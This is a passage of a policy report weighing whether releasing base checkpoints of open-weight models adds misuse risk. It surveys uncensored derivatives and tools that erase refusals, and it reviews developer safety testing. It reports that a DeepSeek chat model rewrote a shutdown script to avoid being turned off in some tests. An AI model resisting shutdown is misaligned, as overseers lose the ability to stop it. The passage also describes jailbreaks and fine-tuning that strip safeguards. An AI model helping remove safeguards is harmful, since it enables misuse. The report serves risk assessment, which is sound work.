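Tamirisa's team assumed that the attacker has the protected weights but wouldn't use a large fraction of the original pretraining compute on an attack, since anyone with that much compute could train an unprotected model. Releasing the base breaks this assumption because the attacker can then download the product of all that pretraining without the safeguard.

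How much this matters depends on how hard the safeguard is to break. For someone who mainly wants the missing knowledge, the benefit of a base release is roughly:

saving = cost of restoring the knowledge in the chat weights − cost of getting it from the base

If another route is cheaper than attacking the chat weights, its cost replaces the first term.

Restoring medical knowledge to Glarou and Jaggi's largest model took 150,000 tokens of fine-tuning after filtering and unlearning, and 100,000 after filtering alone. If a developer published the unlearned model and then the filtered base, the second release would save an attacker only 50,000 tokens. The saving is trivial because the unlearning was weak.

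Suppose someone invents a post-training method as strong as suppression during pretraining. Restoring the knowledge in the chat weights would take 2.09 million tokens, and the same base release would save about 2 million, or 40 times as much. If undoing the method took attackers years of expert work, the base release would save them all of that work. Each improvement in post-training safeguards therefore makes a base release more harmful, while an improvement in pretraining safeguards doesn't, because it also makes the base harder to misuse.

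No post-training method yet seems to produce safeguards nearly as durable as those in the worked example, which took 150 hours to remove. Today's methods give a developer little protection, so it loses little by releasing the base.

The formula leaves out the base checkpoint's weaknesses as an assistant. A person working on a long project might need the base's knowledge and the chat version's skills. If they had both, the base could supply facts for the chat version to work with. It might also supply some of the text needed to retrain the chat version, which would make the need for training data less of an obstacle than O'Brien's team was counting on. None of these studies tested either possibility.

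Instead of withholding the base, a developer with a strong post-training safeguard could apply the same method to the base before publishing it, as *TamperBench* did with Llama-3-8B. This would keep the base from being an easy way around the safeguard, but it would also make the base less useful to researchers who want to study what pretraining alone produces.

### Models that are public with and without the safeguard

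Some open models with post-training safeguards also have public unprotected versions. *TamperBench*, for example, includes five protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their creators published the weights so that others could test them, but anyone can also download Meta's original base and chat checkpoints. O'Brien's team likewise released models both with and without circuit breaking. In all of these cases, someone looking for harmful help would have no reason to attack the protected version.

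These are research models, so their safeguards were never meant to keep knowledge from the public. But these examples show that a safeguard accomplishes little when the same model is available without it. Withholding the Llama 3 base wouldn't have helped, because the ordinary chat weights were also public. A base release matters most when every public chat version has the safeguard.

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which discusses its open Inkling models, Thinking Machines says that developers can't treat refusals as a durable safeguard. The company describes reducing dangerous knowledge, whether by choosing pretraining data or by post-training, as an active research question.

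### When the dangerous knowledge comes later

The base checkpoint can also be the safer of the two. If a model learns a dangerous ability only during post-training, the base lacks it. This could happen with hacking if a model learned to find and exploit software flaws mainly by practicing as an agent. Thinking Machines hypothesizes that some dangerous abilities don't appear unless a developer trains for them. If so, an attacker who wanted those abilities would choose the chat weights, and publishing the base would not add to that risk.

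"Later" has to mean after the developer saved the base checkpoint, because the base includes whatever the model learned in midtraining, the last part of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strict filter flagged a slightly larger share of documents in midtraining than in the main stage. A developer that filtered only the main stage could teach the model some of the filtered-out knowledge during midtraining, before saving the base.

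A chat version might contain more knowledge of hacking than its base but, after unlearning, less knowledge of viruses. Releasing the base would then add no hacking risk but could add biological risk, so a developer has to compare the checkpoints separately for each kind of harm.

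## What people download and what offenders use

Download counts, surveys of uncensored models and known cases of misuse give some idea of how often people choose base checkpoints when other versions are available.

### Downloads of base and chat checkpoints

Nearly everyone who downloads the largest open models wants the chat version. The Hugging Face page for *DeepSeek-V4* showed these counts on 26 May 2026, a few weeks after the April release:

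| Model | Base downloads | Chat downloads | Chat downloads per base download |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 11,400 | 2.97 million | About 260 |
| V4-Flash | 11,900 | 1.72 million | About 145 |

The counter covers the last 30 days, according to a reply in *Model download statistics*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum. Under the rules in Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, each request for certain files, such as a model's configuration file, counts as a download. The figures also include repeat downloads by the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. If a company starts 500 cloud servers that each fetch the chat model, it can add 500 downloads.

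This probably inflates the chat counts more than the base counts, because companies build products on chat models. But people who use a chat model through a website download nothing, so the counts exclude them. The actual ratio of chat users to base users could be far from 260 to 1, though base users are very likely a small minority.

People download smaller base checkpoints much more often than larger ones. In August 2026, the 2-billion-parameter base checkpoint of Qwen3.5, from Alibaba's model team Qwen (2026), had about 1.29 million monthly downloads. The 9-billion-parameter version had about 430,000, although Qwen recommends it for fine-tuning and research, "not direct interaction."

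The base version of one older model was downloaded more than its chat versions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, recorded about 20 million total downloads for the base checkpoint Mistral-7B-v0.1, compared with 12 million and 10.5 million for two of its chat versions. Size probably explains much of the contrast with DeepSeek. A hobbyist can fine-tune a model with 2 or 7 billion parameters on one GPU, but hardly anyone can do that with a model of 1.6 trillion.

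Even a few downloads could have a large effect, because someone who knows how to train models can turn a base checkpoint into an assistant without refusals and publish it. If one of the 11,400 downloads of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base led to such a model, that model could reach more people than all the other downloads combined. But the same person could usually start from the chat weights with less work, so the base release matters only if it leads to a better uncensored model or an earlier one.

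### The supply of uncensored models

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety behavior. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies of such models, or about 2.4 per original. Compression lets people run a model on an ordinary computer.

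Most makers of uncensored models (61%) published only one. Copying is much more concentrated. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them runs a public system where people can request models. Other people made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from a single maker, huihui-ai.

These copies make uncensored models hard to remove. One of the three big copying accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of that account's models still circulate. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they had identified were also on at least one of five other hosting platforms. So a developer deciding whether to release a base checkpoint can assume that existing uncensored versions of its chat model will stay available.

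Production sped up in November 2025, after the release of Heretic, a program that removes a model's refusals with a single command. Makers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months. Over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of makers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. By early 2026, makers were using Heretic for 54% of new originals.

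10a Labs also identified 1,643 public software projects on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. The number of these projects began to grow in mid-2025, before Heretic's release, as Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models with one command, became better established. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the projects, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. Convenience seems to matter more to these developers than the number of models available, which puts base checkpoints at a disadvantage.

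10a Labs classed 411 of the projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It called the rest ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The 25% is rough, because an AI model classified the projects and nobody checked its results against human judgments. Lin and colleagues had two people review a smaller set of 229 projects, and the reviewers judged 14 (6%) to be malicious. That study used narrower categories and an earlier sample, so the two figures don't show that malicious use has grown. Most of the projects 10a Labs found are obscure, with an average of about seven "stars," GitHub's version of likes.

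An earlier survey, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), found 8,608 altered models on Hugging Face by searching for words such as "uncensored" and "jailbreak". Sokhansanj then sent 50 harmful or otherwise restricted requests to 20 of them and to five unmodified models. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. In the preprint, the figures were 74.1% and 18.8%.

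About 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense, so refusal removal had rarely broken them outright. Model size made no consistent difference to compliance. On requests for harmful instructions, such as help with phishing, average compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. However, the selection of 20 models favored larger and more recent releases. The search terms also included "roleplay", so some of the 8,608 models may be role-playing models whose makers never tried to remove refusals.

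The altered models in Sokhansanj's survey had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total by September 2025, while one popular chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Uncensored models were therefore a small part of open-model use, but thousands were available.

### Which checkpoint they start from

Neither survey distinguishes between uncensored models made from chat checkpoints and those made from base checkpoints. 10a Labs gives figures for "base models," but it uses the term loosely, to include chat checkpoints.

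Lin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They sampled 12 uncensored models for each of four ways of making them, sent 55 harmful requests to these models and their parent models, and counted the responses without a refusal phrase.

| How people made the uncensored model | Parent models | Uncensored models |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Erasing the refusal direction | 12.5% | 68.0% |
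| Merging several models | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compressing a model | 71.9% | 68.1% |

The parents in the first two rows refused most requests, which suggests that most were chat checkpoints, since base checkpoints tend to refuse less. But the sample is small, and a group with an average of 20.6% could easily include a few base checkpoints. The last two rows are weaker evidence, because people who merge or compress models often start from ones that are already uncensored.

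The spread of Heretic also suggests that people start from chat checkpoints. Heretic erases refusals, which is useful only if a model refuses to begin with. If Heretic accounts for over half of new originals, most of them probably come from chat weights.

Some uncensored models have still been made from base checkpoints, and these may account for a larger share of use than of the number published. Of the 1,643 projects that 10a Labs found, 499 (30%) use Dolphin models. At least two Dolphin models, the ones in Messenger's experiment, came from Llama base checkpoints. Lin and colleagues report that the makers of Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9 also started from a base checkpoint, Mistral's, and trained it on conversations with the refusals removed.

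Dolphin may not have needed base releases. 10a Labs attributes its popularity mainly to its default place in Ollama's library. When Venice.ai commissioned a new Dolphin model built on Mistral-Small-24B, Dolphin's creator combined fine-tuning with a form of refusal-direction editing. That would make little sense for a model that didn't already refuse, so the creator probably started from chat weights or, much less likely, added refusals along the way. If the creator did start from chat weights, then even the best-known maker of uncensored models from base checkpoints can make one without a base checkpoint.

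Better counts would require more accurate labels. Qwen's page for Qwen3.5-9B-Base describes the model as "pre-trained only" but lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training." Lin and colleagues say their program wrongly classed Llama-3.2-1B, which they describe as safety-trained, as uncensored. But by Meta's naming convention, that file is the base checkpoint, since the chat version has "-Instruct" in its name, so the program may have been right.

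Lin's team also counted models that lacked safeguards as uncensored, so its total of 11,598 includes ordinary base checkpoints. Five of the ten most downloaded models on its list are unaltered base checkpoints: Mistral-7B-v0.1, GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-Neo. Together they had about 50 million downloads, more than a quarter of the total implied by the team's average. Many of those downloads probably came from researchers and automated tests, so they are poor evidence of demand for harmful answers.

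### How soon they appear

An uncensored derivative can follow a chat release within about a day. Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 16 April 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Tongyi Lab Open Sources Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Model* (2026). Hugging Face lists an uncensored derivative by the account HauhauCS that was last modified on 17 April, so it was public by then.

HauhauCS's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B Uncensored HauhauCS Aggressive* quickly became popular. On 25 May, its page showed 1.32 million downloads in the previous month, over 100 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had at about the same time. By June the monthly count had reached 2.39 million. The number of people who downloaded it is surely smaller, because the page offers the model at several levels of compression and Hugging Face counts each file of this type separately.

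Alibaba doesn't appear to have released a base checkpoint for this model. Qwen's Qwen3.6 collection listed only chat versions in July, three months after the release. In the worked example's terms, withholding the base could have kept novices from getting harmful help for about a day at most, because after that anyone able to run the model could download a version without refusals.

A single case doesn't establish how quickly derivatives usually appear, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was an obvious target because it was new, popular and small enough to run on a good home computer. But two broader findings fit the same pattern. Sokhansanj saw the number of altered models jump after major open releases, and Young's November 2026 study found public uncensored derivatives for nine of its ten starting models.

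The evidence is weakest for very large models. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the entries 10a Labs found. A derivative of a trillion-parameter model may take longer to appear, and fewer people would compress and copy it. The base release could therefore matter for longer, but mainly to people with access to a data center.

### What offenders use

Lin and colleagues looked for uncensored models behind websites, open-source programs and products advertised on criminal forums. They used settings pages, user discussions and network traffic to identify the models behind 52 web applications. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. They classed all of these services as malicious, although erotic role-play between adults is legal in many places, so their totals reflect sexual content more than serious crime. But one role-play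 site, Muah.AI, which had over 14,000 active users, hosted prompts that described child sexual abuse.

The three models these applications used most were MythoMax-L2-13b, lzlv_70b and Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral, all of which are modified models, not plain base checkpoints. Most of the applications also let users choose censored or closed models, so even people who run such services don't depend entirely on uncensored ones.

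On three criminal forums, the team found 32 listings that involved models it had classed as uncensored. Twenty promoted finished products, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free alternative to the commercial products. The cases in the table come from this study, from 10a Labs and from a 2026 NPR story, WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

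| Case | Model behind it | Kind of model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals in 2023 | GPT-J, according to the seller | Base | Lin and colleagues |
| HitlerGPT, a program that imitates Hitler | Pythia-410M, fine-tuned on Hitler's speeches, books and letters | Made from a base | Lin and colleagues |
| Muah.AI | Two Dolphin models | Uncensored | Lin and colleagues |
| A forum guide to building a private malware assistant | Four models with "uncensored" in their names | Uncensored | Lin and colleagues |
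| A hacking assistant and a malware generator from one GitHub user | Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral | Uncensored | 10a Labs |
| A person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives | An unnamed "uncensored" AI | Uncensored, by the person's own account | WNYC |

GPT-J is the only unmodified base checkpoint in the table, and it comes from an earlier period. Its developer, EleutherAI, never published a chat version, so anyone building on it had no chat weights to start from. A criminal choosing an open model now can usually pick a working assistant. The WormGPT name is also no longer tied to GPT-J. 10a Labs found at least one WormGPT clone among 77 GitHub projects that use either Venice.ai's paid service or the Dolphin model Venice.ai commissioned.

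HitlerGPT is closer to the case that worries critics of base releases, because its maker trained a base checkpoint, Pythia-410M, on harmful material. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the resulting model answered nearly all of 192 hateful requests. Pythia-410M is a tiny research model, but the example does show that people use base checkpoints this way. It doesn't show that they need to, because fine-tuning can also remove a chat model's refusals.

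Many offenders never handle a model file. They open a website or message a bot that a developer runs on the chat service Telegram. In 10a Labs' survey, 110 projects mention Telegram. The skill these users need depends on the finished product, not on whether its developer started from base or chat weights. A base release could still affect them indirectly if it gave the developer a better model to build on.

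People with slightly more skill can easily find uncensored models. In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of models with their refusals erased (WYSU, 2026). Anyone can get such models and the tools to make them from Hugging Face and GitHub, although Representative Andy Ogles described the software after the demonstration as available on "kind of the black market."

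None of these records cover private use on people's own computers. The explosives case became known only because the person talked about it in a chat room, and what they said there doesn't prove that the model gave correct or useful answers.

The surveys are also more likely to find uncensored models than base checkpoints. Sokhansanj and 10a Labs searched largely for terms that advertise missing safeguards, and developers have no reason to use those terms for an ordinary base checkpoint. Lin's team found GPT-J because its search included some base checkpoints. A skilled person who prompts a base checkpoint without publishing anything would appear only as another download. The scarcity of base checkpoints in recent cases is therefore fairly good evidence about what people build and sell, but weak evidence about what the most capable attackers do in private.

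## How developers test base and chat releases

Critics of base releases say developers test them less than chat releases. Judging by what developers publish, this seems to be true of safety testing, as they rarely report how much a base checkpoint could help someone cause harm. They do test a base checkpoint's general abilities in detail, because the scores show how well pretraining went.

### What developers report

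*DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) each have separate benchmark sections for the base and chat checkpoints, but neither has a section on safety testing. DeepSeek found that the V4.1-Flash base model roughly matches V4-Pro-Base in knowledge, reasoning and coding with about a third as many parameters. More people can run, and therefore misuse, a smaller model, but DeepSeek presents the smaller size as a gain in efficiency.

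The Allen Institute for AI reports safety scores only for the post-trained versions of Olmo 3. Its tests of the base model cover subjects such as math, code and general knowledge.

Outside testers have also concentrated on chat versions. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4-Pro and estimated that its capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek later commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate the safety of an updated version. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no say over the findings, which were published as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026).

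Concordia AI tested the chat version of V4-Pro through DeepSeek's online service. It found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the strongest open and closed models in all five areas tested: hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting. The base checkpoint probably has much of the same biological knowledge, but Concordia AI didn't test it.

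The table lists the published tests of each version. It includes two releases without a public base checkpoint, gpt-oss and Thinking Machines' Inkling, because their developers ran the most relevant tests of modified chat versions.

| Release | Tests of the base | Tests of the chat version | Tests of a chat version retrained to be harmful or compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General ability | General ability; five risk areas (by Concordia AI, on the updated version) | None reported |
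| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General ability | General ability | None reported |
| Olmo 3 | General ability | General ability and safety | None reported |
| gpt-oss-120b | None reported | General ability and safety | Biology and hacking |
| Inkling | None reported | Broad safety tests, some by outside groups | Weapons-related science and hacking |

Developers may have run tests that they didn't publish, so outsiders can't tell from the gaps in the table what a developer knew about a base checkpoint when releasing it.

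Developers also tend to document a base checkpoint as part of the chat release. DeepSeek's *Transparency* page lists DeepSeek-V4 as a single entry, and the Hugging Face card for V4-Pro includes V4-Flash-Base in its table of downloads. Someone who reads a safety result for "DeepSeek V4" could easily assume it applies to every file in the release.

### Why the usual safety tests don't suit a base

Many safety tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests. Developers have little reason to run these tests on a base checkpoint, because they haven't yet trained it to refuse. The results are also hard to interpret, as Messenger's experiment showed.

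Tests of dangerous knowledge are more informative. A developer can give a base checkpoint a few worked examples, followed by multiple-choice questions about biology or hacking. DeepSeek already uses this method for ordinary exams, and O'Brien's team also used biology questions to test its filtered models. These tests take very little compute compared with pretraining.

In a more demanding test, developers would fine-tune the base and chat checkpoints on the same harmful data and compare the results, as Hossain's team did with small models. This would show whether the base is a better starting point for an attacker. Developers of large models don't seem to publish this comparison, although they have both checkpoints before anyone else does.

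### OpenAI's worst-case test

Some developers instead run a worst-case fine-tuning test: they remove a model's refusals and measure the dangerous ability that remains. The best-known example is OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published alongside gpt-oss in August 2025.

OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking, rather than only making it compliant. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, while letting it browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model as a coding agent on "capture-the-flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

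The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in both areas. They were at most slightly ahead of other open models in biology. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model and that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. The biology tests covered long written answers, laboratory protocols and the practical knowledge needed to fix failed experiments. The hacking tests included a simulated network. Outside experts commented on the method, and OpenAI published the recommendations it did and didn't adopt.

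This is fairly strong evidence about what an attacker could get from the chat weights in 2025, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training tools. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of misuse. OpenAI also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research, but tested only the ordinary version for that.

### Thinking Machines' test

Thinking Machines tested Inkling and Inkling-Small before releasing their weights. Its own safety tests included harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages, paired with similar-looking harmless ones. Four outside organizations then tested Inkling, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons-related science, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage.

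For the third test, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and tested their abilities in the same two dangerous areas. The compliant versions gave no help beyond what existing open models could provide. The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

It also recognized that a release isn't safe just because the model matches existing ones, and considered whether Inkling's features or accessibility could make dangerous abilities easier to use. A developer deciding whether to release a base checkpoint has to make the same kind of judgment.

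The main difference from OpenAI's test is that Thinking Machines describes training its models to stop refusing, while OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to get better at dangerous tasks. An attacker with good training data could train Inkling to get better at those tasks too, so the Inkling result is probably further from the worst case than OpenAI's.

### When a test of the chat version covers the base

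Developers can learn a lot about a base checkpoint from a worst-case test of its chat version. Suppose a developer post-trains the checkpoint into a chat model, removes the refusals and then trains the model on dangerous tasks. These steps are one way to fine-tune the base, and they cost more than most attackers could afford. If the final model still isn't dangerous, someone who starts from the base with a smaller budget is unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

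This reasoning holds only if post-training didn't remove anything an attacker would want and the developer brings out the model's abilities about as well as an attacker could. The table illustrates this with made-up scores on a 100-point test of dangerous ability. The attacker's scores assume that the attacker removes any refusals and trains the checkpoint as well as they can.

| Situation | Developer's result for the chat version | Attacker's best result from the chat version | Attacker's best result from the base | Added by releasing the base |
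|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough test, ordinary safety training | 60 | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| Weak test, ordinary safety training | 45 | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| Thorough test, knowledge removed after pretraining | 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

In the second row, the developer underestimates the danger by 15 points because it fine-tuned the model badly. That is a serious mistake about the chat release, but releasing the base adds no risk, because an attacker can get the higher score from the chat weights too. In the third row, the developer measures the chat version correctly but misses the danger of the base, because unlearning removed knowledge from the chat version that the base retains.

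Weak testing therefore mainly makes total risk harder to estimate. Removing knowledge after pretraining affects marginal risk, because the base still has that knowledge. A developer that used unlearning would need to test the base separately, even if its test of the chat version was excellent.

Post-training can also accidentally weaken some of a model's abilities, and may have weakened DeepSeek-V4-Pro's recall of short facts. Such differences are probably too small to change most release decisions, but a developer can check for them by testing both checkpoints on dangerous knowledge.

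The gpt-oss test probably covers the unpublished base fairly well. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, using filters it had developed for GPT-4o, so the base has that protection too. The fine-tuned model could also find some of the missing information by browsing the web. The case for Inkling is a little weaker because its fine-tuning was less ambitious.

A worst-case test also measures only what a skilled developer can get out of a model, not how hard it is for other people to do the same. This doesn't matter much if the result is harmless, because making a harmless ability easier to reach does little damage. But when the result is dangerous, the developer still needs to know whether novices would find the base model easier to use than the chat weights, which neither company's test measured.

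### Reasons for releasing or withholding a base

OpenAI and Thinking Machines don't seem to have publicly explained their decisions about base checkpoints. OpenAI's worst-case test supports releasing the gpt-oss chat weights, and much of the same evidence would support releasing the base. OpenAI may have withheld the base for other reasons, such as protecting information about its pretraining data or avoiding complaints about offensive output. Microsoft's stated reason for withholding the Phi-4 base was unwanted output, not test results.

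Developers could also follow Thinking Machines' general recommendation to expand access in stages and choose the most open option that the evidence supports. One stage is a hosted fine-tuning service, such as the company's Tinker, where customers can train a model on their own data without receiving the weights. The provider can monitor what they do and cut off access.

A developer could offer a base checkpoint this way before deciding whether to publish it. Customers who want to train their own assistant could use it, though a download would serve them better. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need more direct access, which Thinking Machines suggests giving to vetted safety researchers. If the chat weights are already public, these restrictions add little protection unless the base offers attackers something the chat version doesn't.

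### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, which regularly releases base checkpoints, published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing severe risks. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes separate assessments for downloadable weights and for models that DeepSeek runs on its own servers. Approval to offer a model online doesn't include approval to publish its weights.

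DeepSeek assigns each model a separate level in each of four areas: hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The table summarizes the levels as described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
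|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading closed models | Further risk analysis, protective measures and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below DeepSeek's "red lines" for unacceptable risk |

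The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from departments such as safety, legal and product, and can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate safety separate from those that manage releases. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, so outsiders may have trouble checking whether an L3 release met the conditions.

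The journalist 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek will record each risk's severity and likelihood, how uncertain those estimates are, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. Recording cumulative contributions partly addresses the objection that many small increases can add up, although a record doesn't by itself limit the total.

For a base release, the most useful record would compare the base with DeepSeek's own chat weights. A comparison with the strongest open model could miss dangerous knowledge that the base has kept and the chat version has lost, because the base could still rank below a competitor's model and count as L1.

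The order of release could also matter, as it did in the worked example. If DeepSeek counts its own models in the comparison, publishing a strong chat version first could move a slightly weaker base checkpoint from L2 to L1. Assessing both checkpoints before releasing either would avoid this.

### Testing without guardrails is not testing without refusals

DeepSeek plans to test every candidate for open release without its service-level guardrails, which are the filters and other protections that run on its servers and don't come with the weights. A chat checkpoint without these guardrails still has its trained refusals, although ChinaTechNews suggests that the weights then run "unrestricted."

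Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant tests without guardrails and 12% with them. Jailbreaks adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

The large drop in scores under the jailbreaks means the model still had refusals or other trained habits to defeat. An attacker with the weights can remove refusals more thoroughly than a jailbreak can, so even the unguarded results may understate what the downloaded model would do. Refusals can also hide a model's abilities during a test, because a model that refuses a question gets no credit for knowing the answer. Concordia AI checked its test records for refusals.

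Testing the chat version without guardrails therefore covers neither a base checkpoint nor a chat version with its refusals removed. The news accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention a worst-case fine-tuning test. If DeepSeek doesn't run one, it will have less evidence about its base releases than OpenAI had about the gpt-oss base model, which it never published.

### How a base checkpoint fits into DeepSeek's policy

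Accounts of the policy don't mention base checkpoints. DeepSeek assigns levels to each candidate release, which could include a base checkpoint released on its own. But when DeepSeek publishes the base and chat versions together, it might treat them as one release and test only the chat version.

In every future model card, DeepSeek should state that it has assessed the model, list the risks it considered, summarize the results and give its reasons for publishing. Because base and chat checkpoints can share a card, one statement might appear to cover both. The statement would be more informative if DeepSeek named each checkpoint it had tested.

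Some parts of the policy also apply differently to a base checkpoint. 程 reports that DeepSeek evaluates what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. The question of what a model can do applies equally to the base and chat checkpoints. But a base checkpoint's tendencies depend heavily on the text someone gives it, so developers can learn little about them by testing the chat version's tendencies.

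The protections differ too, because the base model has DeepSeek's pretraining filters but not its safety training. DeepSeek says that for L2 models it will favor measures that still work after release, a standard that ordinary refusals don't meet.

If a model is too risky, DeepSeek can postpone the release, switch to a different version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). If it removed them only after pretraining, it would have to withhold the base checkpoint or remove them from it too. Other companies could soon face the same choice. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that Alibaba and Tencent also plan to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open weights.

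For now, the policy would probably not stop DeepSeek from releasing a base like V4-Pro-Base. Concordia AI found that the updated chat version was behind the strongest open model in every area, which would put it at L1 if DeepSeek's own tests gave the same result. The base is probably at the same level, because it has similar knowledge and less training in using that knowledge.

The policy's status is also unclear. 观察者网 reported on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and relied on copies others had saved. The article did not explain why the document was gone. DeepSeek might have taken it down to correct it, or might be reconsidering the policy.

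### What official guidance asks for

In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission counts a developer's work on a model after the main pretraining run starts as part of the same model's life cycle. A base checkpoint and the chat checkpoint made from it would therefore normally be versions of one model. This makes it harder to argue that the developer's risk assessment can leave out the base, but it doesn't guarantee that the base will be tested separately.

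The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, from the same month, sets out safety commitments for developers of the most capable models. Those who sign agree to bring out a model's abilities in tests about as well as realistic attackers could, and the code lists fine-tuning as one way to do this. Testing an open-weight model with its refusals in place would be hard to reconcile with that commitment.

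In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on misuse that recommends assessing marginal risk. For a base release, that means testing both checkpoints, or at least having good reason to think that the test of the chat version covers the base.
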